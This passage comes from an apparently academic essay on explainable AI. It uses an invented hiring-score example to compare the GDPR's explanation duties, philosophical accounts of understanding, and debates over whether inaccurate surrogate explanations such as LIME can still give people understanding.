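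The right in Article 15(1)(h) concerns decisions based solely on automated processing. April's case clearly qualifies if the company automatically rejects everyone below 60, and it may still qualify if the hiring manager makes the final choice. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* cites an earlier CJEU ruling, *SCHUFA* (2023), which treated a credit score as an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding on a contract. A court might well reason similarly about a manager who nearly always follows the ranking, although the score in *SCHUFA* came from an outside agency and April's may not.

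Neither April's score alone nor a statement that the company "considers education, experience and test results" would be enough. Such a statement is about as informative as what CK received. A neural network's weights would also fail. But the CJEU ruled out only *complex* formulas, and the one in April's case is short. With her marks filled in and a sentence about the gap rule, it might be the clearest explanation the company could give her.

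The company could probably also satisfy the court without disclosing the formula. It could tell April that it used her three marks and the length of her career gap, that she scored 53 points and needed 60, and that she would have got an interview without the gap or with a test mark of 80. The Vienna court could accept this kind of explanation for CK, but the CJEU did not say it would always suffice.

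It matters which variations the company mentions. If April hears only about the test mark, she won't know to object to the penalty for the gap. That penalty may be her best ground for contesting the decision if she spent the gap on parental leave. The company should not be able to leave the penalty out, because the CJEU requires an explanation that lets her understand which of her personal data the company used.

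April could easily follow such a message, but she would find it hard to check. The Vienna court wanted the expert's much longer list because it thought CK could not otherwise verify what the agency told her. A data protection authority could check the message for April, but then the authority would be examining the formula instead of her.

### How much understanding, and who decides

None of these definitions and provisions specifies how much a person must understand. The CJEU comes closest, because it ties the explanation to the task of contesting the decision. But how much April needs to understand to do that depends on her objection. If she complains that the company recorded her test mark wrongly, she needs to know only which mark it used. If she argues that the gap rule disadvantages mothers, she needs to know the rule and probably, like the auditor, how other applicants fared.

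It is also unclear who should judge whether an explanation is good enough. In CK's case, the federal court and the City of Vienna reached opposite conclusions about the same information. The CJEU's judgment mentions no attempt to find out what CK, or anyone else who read that information, had understood. Under NIST's meaningful principle, the recipient's understanding should be the test, but Phillips and colleagues describe measuring it as ongoing work. The "given human audience" in TS 6254 raises the same difficulty as Bohlender and Köhl's "representative", because a company can choose an audience that suits its explanation.

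Most of the legal wording falls between a duty to inform people clearly and a duty to ensure that they understand. The GDPR requires a concise and intelligible form and plain language, which a company can provide without knowing whether anyone has understood. The CJEU goes slightly further by requiring that a person be *able* to understand. Its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), requires an explanation that enables the person "to understand and challenge" the decision. Article 14 of the AI Act also requires only that overseers be enabled to understand. On this reading, the company has probably done its duty if it sends April a clear email, even if she never opens it. NIST's word "understands" would require more, but it is not binding.

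Enabling people to understand takes more than writing plainly. If most applicants read the company's message carefully and still misjudged what would have changed their result, the company could hardly claim to have enabled them to understand it. But someone would have to question the applicants to find that out, and none of these provisions expressly requires the company to do so.

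## What it is to understand an AI system

Researchers, lawmakers and courts want people to understand AI systems, but few of them have said what that involves. Philosophers have debated what understanding is for much longer, though mostly about understanding scientific theories and natural phenomena. Their disputes bear on April's case because she could know several true things about the hiring system and still not understand it.

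### More than a list of facts

Suppose the company tells April only that it rejected her because of her career gap. She now knows a cause of her rejection. Páez, in *Axe the X in XAI* (2024), quotes a similar example from the philosopher of science Henk de Regt. A student correctly answers that global warming happens because of the increase of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. De Regt denies that she understands why the warming happens unless she also grasps how the carbon dioxide causes it, which requires a theory or model of the climate that includes the greenhouse effect. By this standard, April doesn't understand her rejection either, since she doesn't know how many points the gap cost her or that a test mark of 80 would have cancelled the penalty.

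Many philosophers would say that April and the student fail to grasp how things depend on one another. Jonathan Kvanvig wrote in 2003 that a person can know many unrelated pieces of information, but understands only after putting them together. Stephen Grimm gives the example of the New York subway, which a person understands by seeing how its parts relate to and depend on each other. In *The Value of Understanding*, Grimm notes that several scholars think the Greek word *episteme*, the root of "epistemology", meant something closer to this than to knowledge. A person who puts facts together may also learn something new. April might know that a long gap takes off 15 points and that applicants need 60, without noticing that someone with a long gap and a test mark below 80 therefore needs weighted marks of 75.

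Some philosophers think understanding is a kind of knowledge. Grimm argued for this position against Kvanvig and Linda Zagzebski in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?* (2006). In *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes*, he discusses the view, which goes back at least to Aristotle, that a person who already knows that something happened comes to understand why by learning its cause. De Regt's student is a problem for this view unless knowing a cause takes more than being able to name it.

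Part of that argument is about luck. If April finds a scoring rule that a stranger made up on an internet forum, and it happens to be correct, most philosophers would deny that she knows the rule. Kvanvig thinks that a person can still understand in cases of roughly this kind, while Grimm thinks that luck can prevent understanding just as it prevents knowledge. This kind of luck can occur in practice, because a surrogate model can give the right reason for one rejection by accident.

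"Grasping" is vague, and Alison Hills (2016) makes it more definite by listing what people can do if they understand why something is so. Among other things, they can follow an explanation of it, explain it in their own words, and draw conclusions about similar cases. April could do little of this after hearing only that her gap was the cause.

Understanding also comes in degrees. April either knows that the pass mark is 60 or she doesn't, but she can understand the scoring a little or a lot. *Explicating objectual understanding* builds this into its definition. To understand a subject, a person must first be sufficiently committed to some theory of it. How well the person understands then depends on how far they can make use of the theory, how well it answers to the facts, and how well justified they are in accepting it. One can do well on one of these scales and badly on another. If April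 relied on the surrogate's rule that every long gap costs 15 points, she could calculate scores fluently from a partly false theory. (Philosophers disagree about whether she would then understand at all.)

### One output or the whole system

Philosophers distinguish *understanding why* something happened from *objectual understanding*, or understanding a whole subject or object, such as the subway. April wants to understand why she scored 53, while the auditor wants to understand the system. A person can have one kind of understanding without the other. April could see exactly how her marks and her gap produced 53 even if the system had further rules, for other kinds of applicants, that she didn't know about. The developer may understand every rule, but she can't tell why April scored 53 until she sees April's application. She can then work it out in a moment because the formula is so short,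 but the engineers behind a large neural network often can't use what they know about the system to explain a single answer at all.

Páez doubts that the usual explanations of single outputs provide even understanding why. He objects that counterfactual explanations show people how to change an output, and feature attributions show which features mattered, but neither shows why. He prefers surrogate models of the whole system, such as small decision trees, because users can see how the features interact and can follow other branches to other results. April's attribution supports his objection. It is true that the gap lowered her score by 15 points, but the attribution leaves out that this happened because her test mark was below 80. However, the company could add that condition and still be explaining only her score, so the trouble seems to lie in what these methods leave out, not in explaining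 one output at a time.

### Whether understanding requires an explanation

Michael Strevens holds that there is no understanding without explanation. In his view, as summarised in *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding* (Stuart, 2025), to understand a phenomenon is to grasp an explanation that lays out its causes and leaves out whatever made no difference. A good explanation of April's score would therefore omit the exact length of her gap, since 18 months lowers the score as much as 24. Kareem Khalifa takes understanding to be knowledge of explanations, and holds that people understand better as they know more of the relevant explanations and how these fit together.

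De Regt requires an explanation too, but he adds that it must rest on a theory that is intelligible to the person, meaning roughly that the theory has qualities that help the person use it. The hiring formula is intelligible in this sense to anyone who can multiply, while a list of a network's weights isn't intelligible even to the engineers who trained it.

Peter Lipton disagreed with the view that Strevens and Khalifa share. He thought explanations are valuable because of what they give people, such as knowledge of causes, and that people can get the same things in other ways. He said he properly understood why planets sometimes appear to move backwards only after seeing it in a planetarium. Someone who has watched such a display may understand the motion but be unable to explain it in words.

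A company could build something similar for its applicants. Suppose April gets a web page with a slider for each mark. She moves the test slider from 79 to 80 and sees her score jump from 53.8 to 69. When she removes the gap, the jump almost disappears. After a few minutes she expects the jump for anyone with a long gap, although nobody has told her the rule.

Whether April has now understood without an explanation depends partly on what "explanation" means. If an explanation is any information that somebody offers in answer to a question, the web page may be one. Strevens could also say that she has grasped an explanation without yet having words for it. Khalifa replies to Lipton that in each of Lipton's cases some explanation would have given the person even more understanding, so explanation remains the standard for judging the other routes. That seems plausible for April, who might never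 think of moving the gap slider but could learn the rule and its exception from one sentence. But it doesn't refute Lipton, who needed only to show that the other routes can lead to some understanding.

### A table and an equation

If understanding means grasping how things depend on one another, there is still the question of whether it is something inside the person or something the person can do. Chen, Grimm and colleagues, in *Machine understanding* (2026), discuss this question mainly for machines, but add that the same distinctions apply to people trying to understand machines. On a *model-based account*, understanding something means having a suitable inner representation of how it works. On an *ability account*, it means being able to do certain things, such as predict what will happen or answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different.

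They compare two imaginary systems that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP is a table of past observations, while EQUATION computes the distance with the formula d = 0.5 × g × t², where g is the acceleration due to gravity and t is the time. The formula ignores air resistance, so it can be less accurate than the table for the times the table covers. On the same test, LOOK-UP is right on 83% of the inputs and EQUATION on 76%.

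A scientist whom Chen and colleagues call Dr Benchmark might say that LOOK-UP understands falling objects better, because he thinks understanding is at least partly a matter of test performance. Dr Decode, who treats test results as only indirect evidence of understanding, might prefer EQUATION because its formula captures how distance depends on time. They could agree on every fact about the two systems and still disagree, until they notice that Dr Benchmark takes performance to *constitute* understanding while Dr Decode takes it to be *evidence* of understanding.

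An ability account need not favour LOOK-UP, though. If the table lists only whole seconds, it has no entry for 2.5 seconds, but the formula gives about 31 metres. Someone who thinks understanding is the ability to handle new cases can therefore agree with Dr Decode's verdict without accepting his reason.

People can resemble the table too. A clerk in the company's personnel office might have memorised the results of 500 past applicants. His colleague has memorised none of them, but she knows the weighted sum and believes that every long gap takes off 15 points. The clerk makes no mistakes about the 500, while she wrongly predicts rejection for some people who had long gaps and high test marks. But when a new applicant comes along, the clerk can only guess from the most similar person he remembers. If the applicant has April's record and a test mark of 80, he will think of April and predict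 a rejection, although this applicant gets an interview. The colleague gets this applicant wrong too, because she is mistaken about the exception, but she will be right about most new applicants. On either account, she seems to understand the system better than the clerk.

The two accounts conflict if the table is complete. If all marks are whole numbers, there are 101 × 101 × 101 possible sets of marks, each with or without a long gap, for a total of 2,060,602 cases. Nobody could memorise them all, but suppose somebody did. This person could predict every applicant's result, and could find out how April might get an interview by searching for the nearest entry with a score of at least 60. According to Chen and colleagues, the philosopher Ned Block used a similar case to suggest that a system relying on look-up tables could mimic intelligence without any understanding.

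A defender of the ability account could accept that the man with the full table understands the system, or could ask him harder questions, such as what April would have scored if the company had set the penalty at 10 points instead of 15. Anyone who knows the formula can answer 58, but the table covers only changes to the applicant, not to the rule. The defender can therefore deny, based on his answers alone, that the man fully understands the system. But a person who answers such questions reliably probably has some inner model of the rule. Chen and colleagues leave open whether the two kinds of account converge in practice.

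Both accounts have difficulties. Those who favour a model-based account must specify which inner representation is the right one, and nobody can look inside April's mind to check whether she has it. Someone may also have the right representation but fail to use it. We might hesitate to say that someone understands Newton's law of gravitation if he keeps misapplying it, even if research showed that his brain encodes the law. Those who favour an ability account must decide how far to generalise from a limited number of correct answers. If the company tests its managers on the same 20 practice cases it trained them on, they may score well without being able to handle the next applicant.

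In practice both camps would have to ask April much the same questions, because her answers and actions are the only way to find out what inner model she has. They would disagree about what her answers show, and about whether someone who has the right model but can't answer understands. Chen and colleagues also discuss two possible additions to either account, a suitable causal history and a subjective experience. But they point out that the *sense of understanding*, the feeling of having understood, is not a reliable sign of understanding.

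### Six kinds of ability

Speith and colleagues look for an account of understanding that would be useful to researchers on explainable AI, and set four criteria for it. Research from the field's various disciplines must support the account. It must be versatile enough to distinguish the kinds of understanding that different people need. It must let researchers test for understanding in experiments. It must also show how understanding helps to achieve *desiderata*, the goals that explanations are supposed to serve, such as fairness or accountability.

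They argue that abilities meet all four criteria, and point out that philosophers, psychologists and educators already use abilities to describe or measure understanding. The criterion about testing favours abilities from the start, since they are easier to observe than inner representations. Someone who prefers a model-based account could use the same tests as evidence of those representations.

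Speith and colleagues sort the relevant abilities into six clusters. The table applies these to the hiring system.

| Ability | April | The hiring manager | The developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizing | reads 53 as a score below the pass mark of 60 | reads "10th" as a place in the ranking | reads a log entry as the gap penalty |
| Assessing | notices that a penalty for parental leave may be unfair | notices that a strong applicant is too low in the ranking | notices a penalty that the program should have waived |
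| Predicting | expects another rejection with a test mark of 78 | expects a rejection for anyone with a long gap, a test mark of 70 and weighted marks below 75 | expects certain scores before running the program on new cases |
| Intervening | raises her test mark to 80 | corrects a wrongly entered gap so that the applicant gets the right score | removes the gap rule without breaking the rest |
| Explaining | tells a friend how the gap and the test mark combined | tells April why she scored 53 | describes every rule and how the rules interact |
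| Designing | could specify a working scoring system herself | could specify one for the company's vacancies | builds one that is both accurate and fair |

Recognizing is usually easy, but many lay people can't read the heat maps and tables of correlations that some explanation methods produce. April predicts by working out the result from her marks, and intervenes by starting from the result she wants and working back to what has to change. To explain, she has to put what she knows into words, which she doesn't have to do to raise her test mark.

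Designing a system is the most demanding, because the designer must specify which components it needs and how they work together. Speith and colleagues say that training a deep neural network doesn't count as designing it, since those who train it don't specify how it works. A complete explanation, covering every component and interaction, would essentially be a design.

Speith and colleagues arrange the clusters in a pyramid, with recognizing at the bottom and designing at the top, but the order isn't strict. A developer who knows nothing about recruitment may be able to explain a score perfectly but not judge whether it is appropriate. Also, not every explanation should aim for the top. The auditor needs to assess whether the system treats groups of applicants differently and predict whether it will continue to, but doesn't need to be able to build it.

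This helps with the low threshold in the definition that Leue and colleagues borrowed from this work. If April can only read "53 out of 100", Speith and colleagues can call this a limited understanding that is enough for some purposes and useless for others. The six clusters let one ask whether April can do what she needs to do, but they don't settle whether she understands the system. Someone still has to decide what she needs to do.

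### What counts as using a system well

A careers adviser who has helped hundreds of people apply to this company might become good at judging who will get an interview and what the others should change, without ever seeing the formula or being able to say how she reaches her judgments. She would have some of the six abilities to a high degree, but hardly any ability to explain.

*Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues, 2023) divides understanding into *comprehension*, or knowing that something is so, and *enabledness*, or knowing how to do something. Both can be shallow or deep. The adviser has fairly deep enabledness and shallow comprehension, like native speakers who always use "I am reading" and "I read" correctly but can't explain the difference. Conversely, a person can know a great deal about spinning wheels and the properties of fibres but be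 unable to spin a usable thread.

Buschmeier and colleagues illustrate the four forms with a short program that prints the verses of a counting song about bottles. The program repeats a block of lines while a counter is above zero, lowering the counter by one each time.

| | Shallow | Deep |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | knows that the lines repeat while the counter is above zero | sees how lowering the counter eventually ends the repetition, and spots that the program will print "1 bottles" |
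| Enabledness | can make the song start at 77 | can rearrange the program so that it prints "1 bottle" |

Buschmeier and colleagues expect comprehension and enabledness to develop together. As people learn to do more, they usually comprehend more, which helps them do still more. They also doubt that anyone could reach deep enabledness by memorising steps, because deep enabledness includes adapting to new situations. The clerk with his 500 results would remain shallow in both comprehension and enabledness. They say that a person with a high degree of both has *agency*, meaning that the person can use what they know flexibly to reach their own goals. They treat the difference between knowledge and understanding as marginal, but their idea of deep comprehension involves many well-connected concepts, so it keeps much of what Kvanvig wanted from understanding.

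Páez holds that people show they understand a system by using it successfully. A person who understands a system can draw correct conclusions about what would happen if things were different, and may also be able to repair the system, profit from it or game it. What counts as success depends on who is using the system and for what.

This seems to include the adviser, who uses the system successfully on behalf of her clients. But Páez also says that a person must be able to identify a system's parts and how they depend on each other, well enough to use that knowledge in different ways. The adviser can't identify the parts. He also wouldn't say that April understood the system if she merely followed the company's hint, scored 80 and got her interview, even though she would have used it with complete success. Evidently a person has to succeed at a range of different uses. Páez also sometimes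 calls use a "sign" of understanding, which suggests that he takes it to be evidence of understanding and not what understanding consists in.

Stuart would have less trouble with the adviser. He is interested in *pragmatic understanding*, which he ties to skills rather than to abilities in general. Someone with good eyesight can see more detail in an X-ray but doesn't understand it any better, whereas a radiologist who has learned to find tumours does. She acquired her skill by practice, unlike her eyesight, and has some control over how she uses it. On Stuart's account, people have pragmatic understanding of a system if and only if they have the skills to manipulate it, or its parts, robustly and successfully to achieve their goals, and are responsible for having gained them. They need not be able to state a method. Stuart cites research on ecologists, who often developed skills before anyone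 had made the corresponding methods explicit.

The requirement of responsibility makes sense for judging what a scientist has achieved. It fits explanations for customers less well, because a company that explains April's rejection properly will try to save her effort. If the message is so clear that she sees at once how to get an interview next time, she hardly deserves praise for it. Stuart allows that very easy tasks, such as learning what a new traffic sign means, may involve a "deviant" and non-praiseworthy kind of pragmatic understanding. But that may be the kind a good explanation should give her. The rest of the account is more useful here, because it distinguishes people who have learned to deal with a system from people who happen to get what they want from it.

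### Understanding without the ability

Daniel Wilkenfeld points out that circumstances can keep a person's abilities from reflecting what is in their mind. Suppose that the developer who wrote the hiring system has a stroke and can no longer speak or write. She can't explain the system any more, and she may not be able to change it. Yet if she can still think the rules through, it would be odd to say that she has stopped understanding them.

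If the company had only cancelled her password, we could reasonably say that she had kept her abilities and lacked only the opportunity to use them, as a pianist can still play when there is no piano in the room. That is less convincing here, because she has lost the language she would need to explain anything.

Speith and colleagues ask whether abilities describe understanding well enough to be useful, without insisting that the description is complete. They add that people often need the ability itself. To challenge her rejection, April may need the hiring manager to explain the decision to her, and a manager who understands it perfectly but can't explain it doesn't help her.

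This is a good reason to require abilities from the manager. But anyone who gives it concedes that having an ability may be different from understanding. Maya Krishnan, who doubts that anyone needs to define understanding for these purposes, likewise regards abilities as a consequence of interpretability and not as what it consists in. The difference matters when people test for understanding. An applicant who reads the company's message in her third language may see exactly how the gap rule works and still explain it poorly in writing. An examiner who equates understanding with explaining would wrongly conclude that the message had failed. Asking her to predict a few scores might have shown that she understood the rule.

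### Parrots and lucky guesses

The opposite objection is that someone may appear to have the ability without understanding. The manager could memorize one sentence, "A long gap lowers the score by 15 points unless the test mark is at least 80," and repeat it to every applicant who complains. Or someone might guess. The hiring system has only two outcomes, so a person who tosses a coin will correctly predict five applicants in a row about once in 32 attempts. If the company rejects nine applicants out of ten, a person who always answers "rejected" will be right 90% of the time.

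Speith and colleagues reply that these people don't have the abilities in question, because repeating a sentence isn't explaining and guessing isn't predicting. Researchers can identify someone who is only repeating an explanation by asking for it in other words, and someone who is guessing by asking about a range of changed cases. A person who answers by tossing a coin would get 20 in a row right only about once in a million attempts. To detect a person who always says "rejected", researchers would have to include plenty of applicants who got an interview.

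This is sound practical advice, but it leaves the account incomplete. If the manager can say the right words without explaining, the defender must say what else explaining requires. It can't be that she says them *with understanding*, since that would make the definition circular. It could be that she handles new questions reliably. But the man with the complete table would still pass every test about applicants, and only questions about changes to the rule would reveal what he lacks. Speith and colleagues grant that, on a more demanding view of understanding, even a reliable test of abilities gives only fallible evidence of it. They say they weren't trying to define what understanding ultimately is.

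A manager with a good explanation tool is a more realistic version of the parrot. She pastes each applicant's question into the tool and reads out the answer. The tool can also rephrase its answer or respond to a question about a test mark of 85. An examiner could take the tool away and test her alone, but she might object that she always has it at work, just as an accountant has a calculator. Chen and colleagues would first ask whether the test is meant to assess the manager's understanding or that of the manager and the tool together. Together they may do everything the company needs. But if she is the person who must notice when the tool is wrong, her own understanding is what counts, and the examiner should test her without it.

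## Whether an explanation must be accurate to give understanding

The rule "every long gap subtracts 15 points" is easy to remember and apply, but it is wrong about some applicants. The problem is worse with a large neural network, because an exact account of its computation would be far too long for anyone to take in, and an account short enough to follow is usually inaccurate. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) describes the same dilemma, using fake review detection as its example. Users may find an explanation that reproduces a model's internals opaque or arbitrary, and may be happy with one that has little to do with what the model did.

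An explanation can be incomplete without being false. "Your gap lowered your score by 15 points because your test mark was below 80" leaves out the weights for the three marks, but everything in it is true. It is harder to say whether people can understand a system through an explanation that is partly false.

### Rudin's argument

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that explanations of black boxes are bound to be false somewhere, and that people should therefore stop using black boxes for high-stakes decisions. She takes an explanation to be a second model, or surrogate, that reproduces most of the black box's behaviour. A surrogate with perfect fidelity would equal the original model and could make the decisions itself, so nobody would need the original. If people still need the black box, the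 surrogate must therefore differ from it somewhere.

A surrogate that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%. Rudin argues that users who can't tell which explanations are wrong can't trust any of them, and so can't trust the black box either.

An average can also hide where the errors fall. Suppose 1,000 people apply to April's company and 100 of them have long gaps. Of those 100, 20 scored at least 80 on the test, and 12 of these 20 have weighted marks of at least 60 but below 75. The system invites these 12, while the surrogate rejects them. The two agree about everyone else, so the surrogate is right about 98.8% of applicants. Yet it is wrong about 12 of the 20 people to whom the exception applies.

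Rudin adds that a surrogate can give the right output for the wrong reason. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model of COMPAS that depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. But age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so race could help predict the tool's scores even if the tool never used it. The hiring surrogate makes a similar mistake about an applicant with a long gap and marks of 90, 80 and 90. It correctly predicts an interview but deducts 15 points that the system didn't.

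Rudin prefers to call surrogates "summaries of predictions" or "trends", and to replace black boxes with models that people can read. She denies that such models are usually less accurate when the data consist of meaningful features, such as test marks. A model with three rules, based only on age and the number of past crimes, predicts new arrests as accurately as COMPAS, which uses over 130 factors. Where such a model is available, her advice seems right. But she admits that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision, and nobody has a short list of rules that could replace a large language model.

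Her argument about fidelity also doesn't fully support her slogan that "explanations must be wrong". A surrogate that is wrong about some cases may still be right about April. The argument also doesn't apply to explanations that aren't surrogates, such as the true statement that April would have got an interview with a test mark of 80.

Some critics go further and call post hoc explanations rationalizations. For example, a manager who rejects an applicant out of dislike may afterwards find a fault in her CV. The fault may be real, but it isn't why he rejected her. According to this *rationalization objection*, a surrogate works differently from the original model and sometimes gives different outputs, so it gives people only the impression that they understand the original. The premises are true of most surrogates, but whether the conclusion follows depends on how inaccurate an explanation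 can be and still give understanding.

### Molecules that don't interact

Philosophers call understanding *factive* if what the person accepts must be true. Páez (2019), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, discusses an example by Duncan Pritchard that supports this requirement. A man believes that vandals burned down his house, but faulty wiring caused the fire, so he doesn't understand why his house burned down. Moderate factivists require only that the central things a person accepts be true.

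Science seems to provide counterexamples. The ideal gas law is

PV = NkT,

where P is the pressure of a gas, V its volume, N the number of molecules, T the temperature and k a constant. A common derivation assumes that the molecules don't interact with each other. They do, but students still seem to learn from the law why a gas in a sealed container presses harder on the walls as it gets hotter. Deliberate distortions of this kind are *idealizations*.

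In *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods*, Catherine Elgin (2022) argues that useful idealizations, which she calls "felicitous falsehoods", reveal patterns because they are inaccurate. One of her examples is a drop forming at a tap. Just before the drop breaks off, physicists can treat the water as a vertical line and ignore gravity, and this idealization shows why different liquids take the same shape at that point. Someone who could calculate every detail of every drop might never notice the common shape, because the details would differ each time. Elgin therefore rejects the idea that idealizations are useful only because human minds are limited.

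A factivist can reply that the false part of an idealization doesn't do the explaining. Sullivan and Khalifa (2019), in *Idealizations and Understanding*, develop a reply of this kind. If physicists drop the false assumption about the gas, they can derive a more accurate equation:

PV/NkT = 1 + B/V + C/V² + …

B covers interactions between pairs of molecules, C those between triplets, and so on. For a thin, hot gas the volume is large, so the added terms almost vanish and the ideal gas law remains. If B/V were 0.001, for example, leaving out the interactions between pairs would change the pressure by about 0.1%. Physicists can therefore learn that the interactions hardly matter without pretending that there are none. The pretence makes the calculation easier and draws attention to what is irrelevant, but Sullivan and Khalifa regard these benefits as mere convenience. If the added terms were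 large, the pretence would mislead people.

Sullivan and Khalifa also imagine people who realise that Einstein's IQ has no bearing on gases only because they believe that gas particles are sentient beings who have banished Einstein. The belief leads these people to a truth, but that hardly makes it valuable reasoning. Sullivan and Khalifa claim only that the known examples of idealization can be read their way, not that a falsehood could never contribute to understanding. *The truth about better understanding?* defends a strictly factive theory against Elgin.

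The reply works best if one can separate the true parts of a model from the false ones. *Models Don't Decompose That Way* argues that many of the best scientific models can't be divided like this. The hiring surrogate can be, because its weighted sum is true, its penalty is true for test marks below 80, and only its penalty for higher marks is false. A surrogate that LIME fits to a neural network may be harder to divide. LIME fits a plain weighted sum to a function that usually isn't one, so every weight may be slightly off. Sullivan and Khalifa don't insist on strict truth, so they could still accept such a surrogate if it were approximately true, but someone would then have to decide how accurate it must be.

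*Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality* quotes a test from Mehmet Elgin and Elliott Sober that might help. They call an idealization harmless if correcting it wouldn't change the predicted value much. By this test, the assumption about molecules is harmless for a thin, hot gas but not for a gas under high pressure.

### Surrogates as idealized models

Páez wants researchers on explainable AI to give up the traditional requirement that a scientific explanation be true. The usual reason for the requirement is that without it, Ptolemy's astronomy would explain the motions of the planets. But a true explanation of an output requires access to what produced it, and Páez holds that people don't have this access to a deep neural network. Researchers who insist on true explanations will rarely be able to offer any. He thinks the standard for understanding is less strict. An engineer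 can surely understand why a bridge collapsed by using Newtonian physics, even though the theory is strictly false. He concludes that researchers should aim at understanding, and may use surrogates to produce it.

He thinks a surrogate should be as faithful as possible while remaining comprehensible to its users. Similarly, a subway map can distort distances, but it must show the right lines, stations and connections. A surrogate must also come with a full account of its limitations.

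Páez's argument is weakest where it moves from the claim that people can't have a true account of a neural network's decision to the claim that they can understand the decision without one. If nobody can give a true account, perhaps nobody understands the decision. His example of using Newton's theory to build bridges supports him only up to a point. The theory is false in ways that make no practical difference to bridges, and engineers know this, but people who use a surrogate for a neural network often don't know how far it departs from the network or where. His claim that a true account is out of reach is also less secure than it was in 2019, because researchers can now trace some of a network's internal mechanisms.

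In 2022 the philosopher Will Fleisher used the comparison with science to answer the rationalization objection. He grants that LIME's surrogates work differently from the original model and sometimes disagree with it. But the ideal gas law also misdescribes how gases work and sometimes gives wrong predictions, and people still learn from it. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, summarises his case that methods such as LIME idealize as scientists do, by simplifying, flagging what makes a difference, and focusing on one causal pattern among many. Suppose LIME explains a refused loan by showing that debt mattered most and giving zero weight to several features with a tiny influence. The zeros are strictly false, but the applicant can learn from them which features she can ignore.

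This shows that a surrogate with some errors can give understanding, which is enough to defeat the objection in its general form, but it doesn't show that any particular surrogate does. A bad surrogate also simplifies, and may give no weight even to a feature that decided the case. Physicists can check that the interactions they left out hardly matter to a thin gas, and anyone who relies on a surrogate needs a similar check. Sullivan similarly complains that Fleisher shows what these methods aim at but not whether they achieve it.

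### Telling idealization from deception

Sullivan begins with a 2021 model of the spread of nitrogen pollution by the Dutch health institute RIVM. To save computation, the model treated nitrogen from roads as spreading only 5 km and nitrogen from farms as spreading much further. This put a disproportionate share of the blame on farms, and the institute later removed the assumption. The ideal gas law also contains a falsehood, so Sullivan concludes that falsehood alone can't be what was wrong with the Dutch model.

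She proposes four conditions for a successful idealization. The conditions must also fit together, so a method can fail even if it would meet each one for some other purpose. The table applies them to the surrogate's rule about gaps.

| Condition | What it requires | "Every long gap costs 15 points" |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | the explanation serves a purpose that suits the situation | suitable if April wants to know why she scored 53 |
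| Idealization practice | a justified way of distorting things, suited to that purpose | could be justified if it distorted only what made no difference |
| Ideals and rules | a test of whether the method lives up to the practice, which the method passes | fails for applicants with test marks of 80 or more |
| User-facing explanation | a message that fits the purpose, with limits that users recognise | fails, because it doesn't mention an exception |

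For the second condition, Sullivan takes *minimalist idealization* from Michael Strevens as a working hypothesis, which means distorting only what makes no difference to the result. She considers several ways to test whether a method does this. One rule requires the surrogate *e* to give the same output as the black box *b* for every input *x* (b(x) = e(x)). Another requires the black box to make the same decision without the features the surrogate treats as irrelevant. A third option weakens either rule so that it need only hold with a probability above some threshold.

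LIME and SHAP fail the first rule. Sullivan cites a 2019 comparison in which the best method approached only 85% agreement with the black box, and LIME often did worse. She knows of no experiment that applies the second rule directly, but other researchers constructed cases in which LIME and SHAP hid the feature that mattered most. She takes this as evidence that the methods don't reliably satisfy the second rule. She concludes that they are prone to "idealization failure" from these earlier findings and the assumption that minimalist idealization is the right standard for them. She suggests that they might do better as a set of models that each capture one aspect of the system, as chemists use two incompatible models of chemical bonds. But several conflicting explanations could easily confuse April, so this approach may suit auditors better.

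Sullivan argues that counterfactual explanations can mislead even though they come from the black box itself and can't be false, because somebody has to select a few from the many that are true. If gender was the main reason for a rejection, a message that lists only what the applicant can change will leave it out. Sullivan thinks this is acceptable if the company presents the message as advice and makes clear that it isn't giving the reasons for the decision. "Score 80 on the test and you will get an interview" is good advice for the applicant, but it would mislead her if the company offered it as the reason for her rejection.

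An explanation can be *deceptive* under Sullivan's conditions even if nobody intends to mislead. Tekkesinoglu (2026), in *When Explanations Deceive*, attributes deceptive explanations partly to technical limitations, cognitive biases and the priorities of organisations. If April's company believes that the rule has no exceptions, an applicant who relies on the rule is no better off than if the company had lied.

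### For whom the simple rule is good enough

Suppose an applicant has a long gap and marks of 70 for education, 60 for experience and 85 for the test. Her weighted marks are 35 + 18 + 17 = 70. The system deducts nothing, because her test mark is above 80, and it invites her to an interview. The surrogate deducts 15, gets 55 and predicts a rejection. The error isn't harmless by Mehmet Elgin and Sober's test, because correcting it raises her score by 15 points and reverses the result. If she reads the surrogate's rule before applying, she may not apply at all.

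The surrogate gets April's own score right, but it would mislead her if she used it to decide whether to retake the test, which is the change she could most easily make. A perfect mark would raise her weighted marks to 35 + 18 + 20 = 73, and the surrogate would still deduct 15, leaving her with 58. She would conclude that no test result could get her an interview, when a mark of 80 would be enough. If understanding her rejection includes being able to say what would have changed it, as ability accounts suggest, then she only partly understands it.

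The rule works better for an applicant with a long gap and a test mark of 40 who can't retake the test. If he asks what would happen with more experience, or without the gap, the surrogate will predict the outcome correctly every time. An explanation therefore has to be accurate about both the explainee's own case and the other cases they need to compare with it.

The company could say where the rule holds by adding, "This applies only to test marks below 80." That would make the message true. The applicant with 85 would no longer have a reason to expect a rejection, though she wouldn't know what to expect instead. April would know not to use the rule to work out what a mark of 80 would do for her, and she might ask the company about it. But she still couldn't tell that 80 would get her an interview.

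Adding a few words, "above that, a gap has no effect", would fill this in. The surrogate would then be identical to the system, as Rudin argues, and the company would have no reason to offer anything simpler. But with a neural network, nobody may know where the surrogate stops being reliable, and the boundary may be too irregular to describe in a sentence. LIME doesn't remove this problem, because its neighbourhood depends on how someone chose to measure similarity between cases, and that choice doesn't guarantee that the surrogate is accurate throughout. Páez's demand that a surrogate's limitations be completely disclosed may therefore be almost as hard to meet as the truth condition he wanted to relax.

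### When a language model explains itself

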